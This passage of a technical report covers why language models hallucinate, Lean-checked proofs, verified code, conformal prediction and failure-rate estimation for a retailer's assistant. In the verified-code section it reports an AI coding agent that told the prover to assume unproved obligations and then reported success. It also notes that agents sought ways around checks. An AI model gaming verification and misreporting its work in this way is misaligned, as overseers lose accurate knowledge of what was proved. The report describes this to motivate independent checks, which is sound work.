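The proof considers two kinds of misjudgement. If the model wrongly accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, it generates each of these with a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. If it also wrongly rejects truths that make up a tenth of real text, a calibrated model must put about a tenth of its output below that threshold. Truths below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, so the rest of that tenth is false. Both kinds of misjudgement therefore lead to falsehoods in the output. The factor of 2 arises because truths and falsehoods each make up half of the test.

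The birthday example fits this formula. For an unknown person, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misjudges 20 percent of the true statements, which is 10 percent of the whole test, and doubling that gives 20 percent.

A better model can avoid some misjudgements. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spells the word out and finds one. But a model can't work out a person's birthday by reasoning if the training text doesn't contain it.

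The theorem applies to calibrated models, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and output "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Training after pretraining can also make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining, but less so after further training.

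Kalai and colleagues blame exam-style grading for the hallucinations that persist after this further training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and giving one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so on average an answer with a 95 percent chance of being right earns half a point, while one with an 80 percent chance loses one point. They argue this from incentives and didn't test how much a change in grading would reduce hallucination.

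### A truth built to contradict every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a different method, the diagonal argument with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list models and questions, and both lists may be infinite. They then define the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.

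| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. Xu and colleagues strengthen this result by making the true answer to question n differ from the answers of the first n models. Model 3, for example, is then wrong about question 3 and every later question, so each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The argument applies to any model that a computer can run, whatever its size or training data.

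The weakness of the result is that Xu and colleagues construct the truth in it to depend on the models. They define hallucination as any departure from that truth, which need not concern anything a customer would ask. The same argument applies to a pocket calculator, which adds correctly even though there is some function it computes wrongly. The theorem therefore rules out a program that learns every possible truth from examples, but not one that answers questions about parcels correctly. Xu and colleagues also conclude that models without external aids can't make safety-critical decisions automatically. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives no error rate for any particular decision.

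Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth fails only about once in a million uses. The paper proves that with enough good training data, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes, even though Xu and colleagues' theorem still holds.

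This more optimistic theorem doesn't give an operator a guarantee either. The program in the proof memorises the answers to all sufficiently short questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, far more than anyone could collect answers for. The proof also assumes that the training answers are acceptable and that the truth doesn't change over time. Unless the developer knows roughly how long the questions will be, nobody can say in advance how much data would be enough. Suzuki and colleagues present the theorem as a rebuttal rather than a method for building a reliable model. They argue that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the fault is in the data or the algorithm, not in the limits of computation.

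### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Since theory doesn't supply the rates, they have to come from tests, and a percentage from a test is easy to misread. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With i incorrect replies, p partially correct ones and a abstentions, the hallucination rate is

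i / (p + i + a).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, publishes results for new models as they appear. In November 2026, it reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its figures from late October were 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false.

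The next table converts the published results of three other models into more familiar measures. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct, % of all questions | Hallucination rate, % | Wrong, % of all questions | Wrong, % of answers graded right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 56 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 26 | 22 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79 | 57 | 12 | 13 |

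Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than a third of GPT-5's hallucination rate, but the answers it gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. It abstained much more often and answered far fewer questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has over twice Haiku's hallucination rate, but gives only about half as many wrong answers per question asked. The test had changed slightly by 2026, so comparisons between the years are approximate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's September 2026 results, at 1 percent.

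The firm's main score, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and scales the result to a range from −100 to 100. A model that never answered would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

None of these percentages applies directly to the retailer, because Jackson and colleagues selected questions that only an expert would be likely to answer and gave the models no documents. The retailer has to test the assistant on its own customers' questions.

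### Right once and right every time

Models also make mistakes on questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that require the same skill but change names, order or layout. Every model attempted each prompt six times, without tools.

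The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer a whole family of prompts correctly in all 16 runs, four for each prompt. By this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8 to 92.4 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the best five, fell from 91.2 to 63.0 percent.

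If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, its chance of 16 correct runs would have been about 70 percent (0.978^16). It did better because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts with mixed results. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer can help with mixed results, but not when the model makes the same mistake every time. Wang (2026) makes the same point about correlated answers in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing*, and says that an error bound that holds for every query is an aspiration for language models.

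These results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The original prompts weren't trivial for people either, since individuals working with pen and paper got 90.8 percent of them right. More than half of the prompts include an image, and visual mistakes account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. On the families without images, the top nine models scored between 83 and 97 percent by the strict measure.

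In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. A retailer with unusual rules could see the same kind of error. If most shops accept returns for 30 days and this one allows 14, its assistant could tell customers they have 30 days even with the correct policy in its prompt.

Letting a model reason for longer helps with some tasks much more than others. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual tasks.

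### What retrieval and search change

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Web search does the same with web pages. Both address rare facts, because the model no longer needs to have learned them in training. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, since software could in principle check the answer against the document and reject any mismatch. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply to models that receive outside knowledge.

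Several things can still go wrong when a model searches for an answer. It may find last year's returns policy, or a page planted by a fraudster. It may also misread the right passage or leave out a condition. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of instructions for treating bacterial meningitis with an antibiotic and a second drug that reduces complications. A summary that gives the correct dose of the antibiotic but omits the second drug contains no false sentence but could still harm a patient. Jackson and colleagues point out that the model also needs enough knowledge to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently for the answer.

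Suppose the retailer's search finds the right passage for 98 percent of questions, and the model reports it correctly 99 percent of the time. The assistant then uses the passage to answer about 97 percent of questions correctly. For the 2 percent where the search fails, the model has to guess or abstain, and Kalai and colleagues note that the usual grading still rewards a guess. Retrieval can therefore make errors much rarer, but how much it helps depends on the documents, the search and the model. Russinovich and colleagues report that the improvement varies with the implementation and the task.

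### What training to abstain changes

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its GPT-6 Astra, without any loss of accuracy. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong, rather than declines to answer, among those it doesn't answer correctly.

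However, abstaining also loses some right answers, because a model that is unsure may still be right. Suppose the retailer's assistant receives 1,000 questions. It has a 99 percent chance of being right on 800 of them and a 50 percent chance on the other 200. If it answers everything, it gives 892 right answers and 108 wrong ones on average. If it answers only when it is at least 90 percent sure, it gives 792 right answers and 8 wrong ones on average. The retailer avoids 100 wrong answers but loses 100 right ones, and staff have to handle the 200 unanswered questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on a related trade-off, which found that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

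The example assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate. The training that turns a base model into an assistant can make its probabilities less reliable, as it did with GPT-4. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times in a row may also appear confident, so a confidence threshold could let that answer through. Statistical rules for choosing the threshold can limit the error rate for a stated mix of questions, but they don't show which of the remaining answers are wrong. To remove the last 8 errors, the retailer would have to give up more of the 792 right answers or check the answers against a source it trusts.

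## When can correctness be guaranteed within limits?

An operator can get some guarantees of correctness in two ways. If a program can test the answer, the operator can check each output with a procedure that doesn't rely on the model. Otherwise, it can measure how the model's confidence relates to its errors on past questions, and release only outputs whose confidence exceeds a calibrated threshold.

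### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers the strongest checks. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Its core, the kernel, takes a precise statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof regardless of its source. If a language model produces ninety-nine flawed proofs and one sound one, the kernel should reject the ninety-nine.

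Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, used Lean in this way for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for more than fifteen years. The conjecture is about polynomials, but it implies that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer, at least for most strings. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it.

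In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had read and understood it. In 2019 he had blogged about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be flawed. Anyone who tried to formalise that attempt in Lean would have got stuck at the faulty step.

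This guarantee depends on the kernel, which can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the false proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past a week-old version of an independent checker through a second, unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after the bug report.

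Lean has since gained four more kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of the new kernels has a machine-checked proof of consistency. Bugs in the compiler that built it could still introduce errors, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. A false theorem would now have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share a bug.

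The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, because their code might exploit bugs in Lean or compromise the computer. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a trusted file. A tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

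### The specification gap

The kernel verifies that a proof supports the formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement means what people intended. Any difference between the formal and intended meanings is called the specification gap.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the gap with Fermat's Last Theorem. A plausible Lean version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because no proof of the statement would compile. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous because a proof of that statement does compile, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

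A formal proof can also prove something other than a paper's main result. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of these cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Readers have to check what the code states, which is a lot of work for some theorems. For example, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

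The written explanation beside a formal statement may be wrong even when the statement is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so Lean verified the theorem but not the written argument, which was still wrong.

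Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written proof uses four additional derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimate needs five. They conclude that Lean's acceptance is not evidence for the written proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. The retailer would face the same problem if its assistant showed a customer a verified refund amount with an explanation the model wrote freely.

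### Verified code and tests

Engineers can prove programs correct in much the same way. The specification then consists of a precondition φ, which describes valid inputs, and a postcondition ψ, which describes acceptable results. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) expresses the claim about a program P roughly as follows:

for all s and t, if φ(s) holds and P turns s into t, then ψ(s, t) holds.

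Suppose the retailer has a function that calculates refunds. Its precondition is that the customer has paid for an item and returned it, and its postcondition is that the refund is no more than the price paid. A function that always returns $0 satisfies this specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls a specification like this unsound, because a program can satisfy it without doing what people wanted. A specification can also be incomplete, meaning it rejects some correct programs. This would happen if the retailer required every refund to go to a bank card and forgot about customers who had paid with gift cards.

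Weak specifications are common when language models write the code. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of those accepted had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as termination but not whether the program computed the right result. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. The other 3.4 percent had postconditions that didn't, though Vempaty and colleagues note that these may still be meaningful.

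Every program their own system verifies must include that reference. Even so, between 11 and 15 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests on two sets of tasks. If the tests and tools were sound, those programs met their specifications, but the specifications didn't capture what the tasks required.

People also write wrong specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code with 161 human-written reference specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

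Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the inputs someone tried, but they can expose errors in a specification if the expected results come from an independent source. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote encryption and networking software and proved properties of it, with 49,280 proof obligations in all. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The error came to light when the researcher connected the program to OpenSSH, an established implementation, and the first encrypted message failed.

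The agents also looked for ways around the checks. When one couldn't prove some obligations, it told the prover to assume them and then reported success. A human reviewer caught this. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

The retailer should therefore run its refund function on a few hundred past cases that staff worked out by hand, even if it has a proof. The proof needn't take much human time. One of Philipp's modules took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer took about six weeks to build something similar.

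### Database lookups and valid formats

Software can check some of a support assistant's statements against records. If a reply gives Monday as the shipping date, software can compare that with the date in the order database. A match guarantees that the reply agrees with the record, but the reply is true only if the record is accurate and belongs to the right order. Looking up an order by surname and postcode, for example, doesn't ensure that it's the right one.

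The software also has to find the date in the reply, which is difficult in free text. Operators therefore often have the model fill in named fields instead of writing sentences. Constrained decoding guarantees that every finished output has the required format, although a reply that reaches its length limit may stop halfway. Before drawing each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the refund field must contain a number with two decimal places, the software allows only digits after "54."

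This does not guarantee that the content is correct. If the customer is owed $54.00, a refund field containing 45.00 is equally valid. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the example of a model that extracts the wrong medication from a clinical note, an error that no later step flags.

An output format can restrict content a little if its permitted values come from a trusted source. For example, if the software allows only order numbers from the customer's own account, the model can't invent an order, but it can still choose the wrong one if the customer has two.

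### How split conformal prediction works

For sentences that none of these checks cover, the operator needs a statistical method. The main one is conformal prediction, which uses past examples to set a threshold that holds for the next example with a known probability. The split version sets the threshold using examples that were not used to build the predictor.

The method is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a program predicts when parcels will arrive, and the retailer wants to promise a range. For each of n past deliveries, it calculates a score, here the number of hours by which the prediction was wrong. It chooses an acceptable failure rate a, sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, where

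k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The error of the next prediction will be no larger than this threshold with probability at least 1 − a.

The proof assumes only that the n old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It falls within the threshold exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1, which has probability k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − a because of how k was chosen. Ties can only raise the probability. Without ties, it also can't exceed 1 − a + 1/(n + 1), as *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) notes, so the threshold is hardly looser than necessary.

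With n = 500 and a = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − a) is 450.9, so k = 451. If the 451st smallest error is 26 hours, the retailer can promise delivery within 26 hours of the predicted time, and the promise will hold with probability 451/501, or just over 90 percent. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the predictor works, though a poor predictor will give a wider range.

Stronger promises need more examples. Since k can't be larger than n, n must be at least (1 − a)/a.

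| Probability promised | Fewest examples |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

With 999 examples, the threshold for 99.9 percent is simply the largest error in the sample. With fewer, no finite threshold carries the guarantee.

The stated probability is also an average over all the sets of examples the retailer might have collected, so the true figure for the set it has may be lower. If the 500 deliveries are independent, the threshold will typically cover between about 87 and 93 percent of future deliveries. With 999 examples and a promise of 99.9 percent, there is a 37 percent chance (0.999⁹⁹⁹) that the threshold covers less than 99.9 percent of future cases. An operator who wants to be confident in its own threshold has to collect more examples than the minimum or set a stricter target.

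### Removing doubtful claims

In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the method to text. Their version splits a reply into claims and gives each one a confidence score, for instance by having a second model compare it with reference documents. It then deletes the claims that score below a threshold and joins the rest into a new reply.

Suppose an assistant's reply contains three claims: the parcel left the depot on Monday (confidence 0.98, true), the customer has 14 days to return the shoes (0.91, true), and the retailer refunds postage (0.62, false). The reply's score is 0.62, the highest confidence of any false claim in it, because deleting every claim with a confidence of 0.62 or less would leave only true ones. A reply without false claims scores 0. The retailer has staff check 500 past replies, calculates a score for each and takes the 451st smallest. If this is 0.85, the assistant deletes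 every claim with a confidence of 0.85 or less, and at least 90 percent of its replies should contain no false claims.

For a 99 percent guarantee, the retailer would take the 496th smallest score. If that score is 0.95, the assistant would also delete the correct sentence about 14 days.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested such filters on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, with reference material supplied. At high factuality targets, the filters often left replies empty or nearly so. The usual measure doesn't reveal this problem because an empty reply counts as factual, so Chen and colleagues also measured how often a reply still contained enough correct information to answer the question. They found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims at least as well as large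 language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

A filter can't add a missing fact, and it can make a reply misleading by deleting one of two claims that belong together. If it keeps "you can return the shoes" but deletes "only if you haven't worn them", every remaining claim may still count as true. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) addresses this by sampling whole replies that score well instead of deleting parts of them. This method met the factuality target and produced more useful replies than filtering, especially when claims depended on each other.

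The method in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) instead produces a set of candidate answers that is guaranteed to contain at least one correct answer with a stated probability. This could help an employee who chooses between drafts, but a customer wouldn't know which answer to believe.

### Declining to answer

The operator can also calibrate when to withhold the whole answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed conformal abstention for language models in 2024. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods only when they answer the same share of questions, because a model can lower its error rate by refusing nearly everything.

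There is a minimum number of questions that any such method must refuse. Let μ be the error rate when the assistant answers everything, α the target error rate among the answers it gives, and p the share of questions it answers. The errors among given answers make up at most αp of all questions. At best, every refused answer would have been wrong, which accounts for another 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and therefore

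share refused = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The retailer's assistant in the earlier example gave 108 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. To reach a 1 percent error rate, it had to refuse at least 9.9 percent of the questions. It refused 20 percent because its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones among the 200 hard questions.

Kotte calculated this minimum refusal rate for open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. On one set of search questions, the models were wrong 80 percent of the time, so they would have to refuse at least 78 percent of the questions to reach an error rate of 10 percent. On a task of extracting fields from text, the average error was about 3 percent, and the minimum was zero. An operator can make this calculation from a small labelled sample before starting calibration.

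Results on hard questions are still modest. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, used measurements from inside the model to improve its confidence scores, and 75 percent of the answers it gave were correct. Part of the difficulty is that a model can repeat a wrong answer with confidence. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this problem for widespread misconceptions. Calibration can keep the promised error rate even with poor confidence scores, but only by withholding more correct answers.

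### When the statistical guarantee fails

The promised rate is an average over all cases. Suppose 80 percent of the retailer's questions are about deliveries and 20 percent are about returns. If the assistant gets 99 percent of the delivery questions right but only 54 percent of the returns questions, it meets the promised rate of 90 percent overall, yet customers asking about returns get a wrong answer almost half the time. The retailer can calibrate each topic separately, but this requires a full set of examples for each one. Even then, it can't tell a particular customer that her answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, because some questions within a topic are harder than others.

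The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each case also missed the target in those 14, at every adjustment speed tested. A stricter monitor avoided false assurance by certifying none of the 16, but it needed the correct answer to every question. Chen and colleagues found that irrelevant, distracting material also broke the guarantee. The January returns and model updates that would invalidate a tested error rate can break this guarantee too.

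A bound calibrated on ordinary cases doesn't cover cases crafted by an adversary, as Ray showed for gates that rely on a fallible judge. Here, a fraudster could rewrite a message until the assistant's false answer receives a high score.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the oracle labels the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues used a small language model as the oracle and checked a sample of its judgements against human ones. Without such a check, an operator knows only that its assistant has been calibrated to agree with another model, which may be wrong.

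### A refund assistant that uses both routes

The retailer can use ordinary code to calculate refunds, and let the model only phrase the reply. Let p be the price the customer paid for an item, r the amount already refunded for it, and t the number of days between delivery and return. The function is

refund = p − r if the warehouse has recorded an unworn return and t ≤ 14; otherwise 0.

A customer returns shoes with a list price of $60, for which she paid $54 after using a voucher.

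1. The model reads her message and selects an item. Constrained decoding allows only items from her own orders, or "unclear".
2. The assistant shows her the item and asks her to confirm it.
3. The function reads p, r and t from the database and returns $54.
4. The model drafts a reply with a marker where the decision belongs. The software replaces the marker with a fixed sentence that states the amount and, if relevant, the 14-day limit.

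The retailer can prove that the function never returns less than zero or more than p − r. The proof wouldn't reveal that a programmer had used the list price for p, so staff should also compare the results with past refunds. They also have to settle any questions the policy leaves open, such as whether the 14 days end when the customer posts the shoes or when the warehouse receives them.

The model's own sentences remain a risk. A filter that rejects any figure outside the fixed sentence would catch "you have 60 days" but not "we'll cover your postage as well". The safest design uses fixed sentences for everything the retailer could be held to, including refusals, and has the model only acknowledge the complaint and ask for missing details, though this makes replies more repetitive.

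The statistical approach is useful for the first step, where no record shows which item the customer meant. Suppose the model selects the wrong item in 2 percent of the 20,000 monthly conversations about returns, and the retailer wants at most 0.5 percent among the conversations it handles automatically. By the formula for refusals, at least 1.5 percent of the conversations, or about 300 a month, must go to staff, and more if the confidence scores are imperfect. The retailer has to recalibrate the threshold whenever the provider changes the model. If it doesn't, more customers will see the wrong item and have to correct it, but the function will still pay only for goods that the warehouse has received.

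## How can an operator estimate how often the system will be wrong?

Even if its refund function is proved correct and its threshold is calibrated, the retailer's assistant will sometimes pick the wrong item, misstate the returns policy or promise to pay postage. The retailer has to use its own conversations to estimate how often this happens, because published benchmarks measure error rates on other people's questions.

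### Looking for faults and estimating a rate

In debug testing, testers deliberately use hard or suspicious cases to find failures, so that engineers can repair their causes. In acceptance testing, testers treat the system as if it were already in service and check whether the evidence supports a stated claim about future failures. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

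Suppose the retailer's engineers test the assistant on 200 awkward cases, such as gifts, split payments and half-used vouchers, and it fails 30 of them. Those failures are worth investigating, but the 15 percent failure rate doesn't estimate how often the assistant will fail customers, because most customers make simpler requests, such as returning a pair of shoes.

The number of faults is a misleading measure of reliability for a similar reason. Zhao illustrates this with the faults in Adams's IBM study that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of them prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

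Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults tend to show up early and engineers fix them first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

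### Weighting failures by use

Before estimating a rate, the retailer has to define a demand, which is one unit of use. For a support assistant, this could be one conversation, ending when the customer has an answer, gives up or reaches a member of staff. The retailer also has to decide in advance whether a handover to staff counts as a failure.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) combines the operational profile with the oracle's verdicts:

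PFD = Σ P(x) · O(x).

The sum runs over all possible demands x. P(x) is the share of demand x in the operational profile, and O(x) is 1 if the oracle counts the system's response as a failure and 0 otherwise. A language model may answer the same message differently each time, so for the assistant O(x) becomes the probability of failure on x. The safety standard IEC 61508 uses PFD only for dangerous failures of a safety function, so an operator who uses the term elsewhere should state which failures it covers.

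Suppose 80 percent of the retailer's conversations are about deliveries and 20 percent are about returns, and the assistant fails in 0.2 percent of delivery conversations and 1.2 percent of return conversations. Its PFD is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.4 percent. If returns make up half of all conversations in January, the PFD rises to 0.7 percent, even though the assistant has not changed.

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o's estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of two sets of reading questions, because it scored 90.9 percent on one set and 55.2 percent on the other.

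### What 3,000 conversations can show

Suppose the retailer randomly samples 3,000 of a month's 100,000 conversations, and staff check each one against the order records and returns policy. They find no failures.

The reasoning behind the test of 300 returns questions gives a general rule. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This equals 5 percent when np is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound is

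p ≤ 3/n, approximately.

For 3,000 conversations, the bound is 0.1 percent, so a test with no failures is compatible with up to 100 failures a month. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that tests of 2,000 runs typically produced no failures, which was not enough to estimate the failure rate.

If staff find 12 failures instead, the estimate is 12/3,000, or 0.4 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7 percent, or between 200 and 700 failures a month. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many conversations.

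An operator should set its acceptance rule before it looks at the results. Suppose the retailer will launch the assistant only if the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is below 0.5 percent. With 12 failures, this bound is about 0.65 percent, so the retailer can't accept the assistant even though the estimated rate is below the limit. It could accept at most 8 failures in 3,000. As Zhao points out, missing the target means the evidence is too weak to show that the true rate is below the limit, but doesn't prove that the rate is above it.

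### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

Staff would need 100 hours to do 3,000 checks at two minutes each. The retailer could use a second language model to judge instead, but that model will also make mistakes.

Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of bad answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. If the true failure rate is 0.4 percent, the share of conversations it flags is

0.80 × 0.4% + 0.01 × 99.6% ≈ 1.3%.

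Reporting the share of flagged answers as the failure rate would overstate it more than threefold. About three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, because good answers far outnumber bad ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let f be the share of conversations flagged, c the share of bad answers the judge catches, w the share of good answers it wrongly flags, and r the true failure rate. Then f = c·r + w·(1 − r), and solving for r gives

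r = (f − w)/(c − w).

For the retailer, this is (1.316 − 1)/(80 − 1), which returns the true rate of 0.4 percent.

The retailer has to estimate c and w from a calibration set of answers that both staff and the judge have assessed. If the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 good answers in this set, the estimate of w is 1 percent, but a different 1,000 might easily have given 0.7 or 1.4 percent. A w of 0.7 percent would give a corrected failure rate of about 0.8 percent, while a w of 1.4 percent would give a slightly negative rate, which is impossible.

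Lee and colleagues' variance formula accounts for this uncertainty. With 3,000 judged conversations and a calibration set of 1,000 good answers and 100 bad ones, the 95 percent margin is about ±0.9 percentage points. Having the judge assess all 100,000 conversations only reduces the margin to about ±0.8, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. If staff check 3,000 conversations themselves, the margin is about ±0.2. When failures are this rare, the judge saves little work unless it hardly ever flags a good answer.

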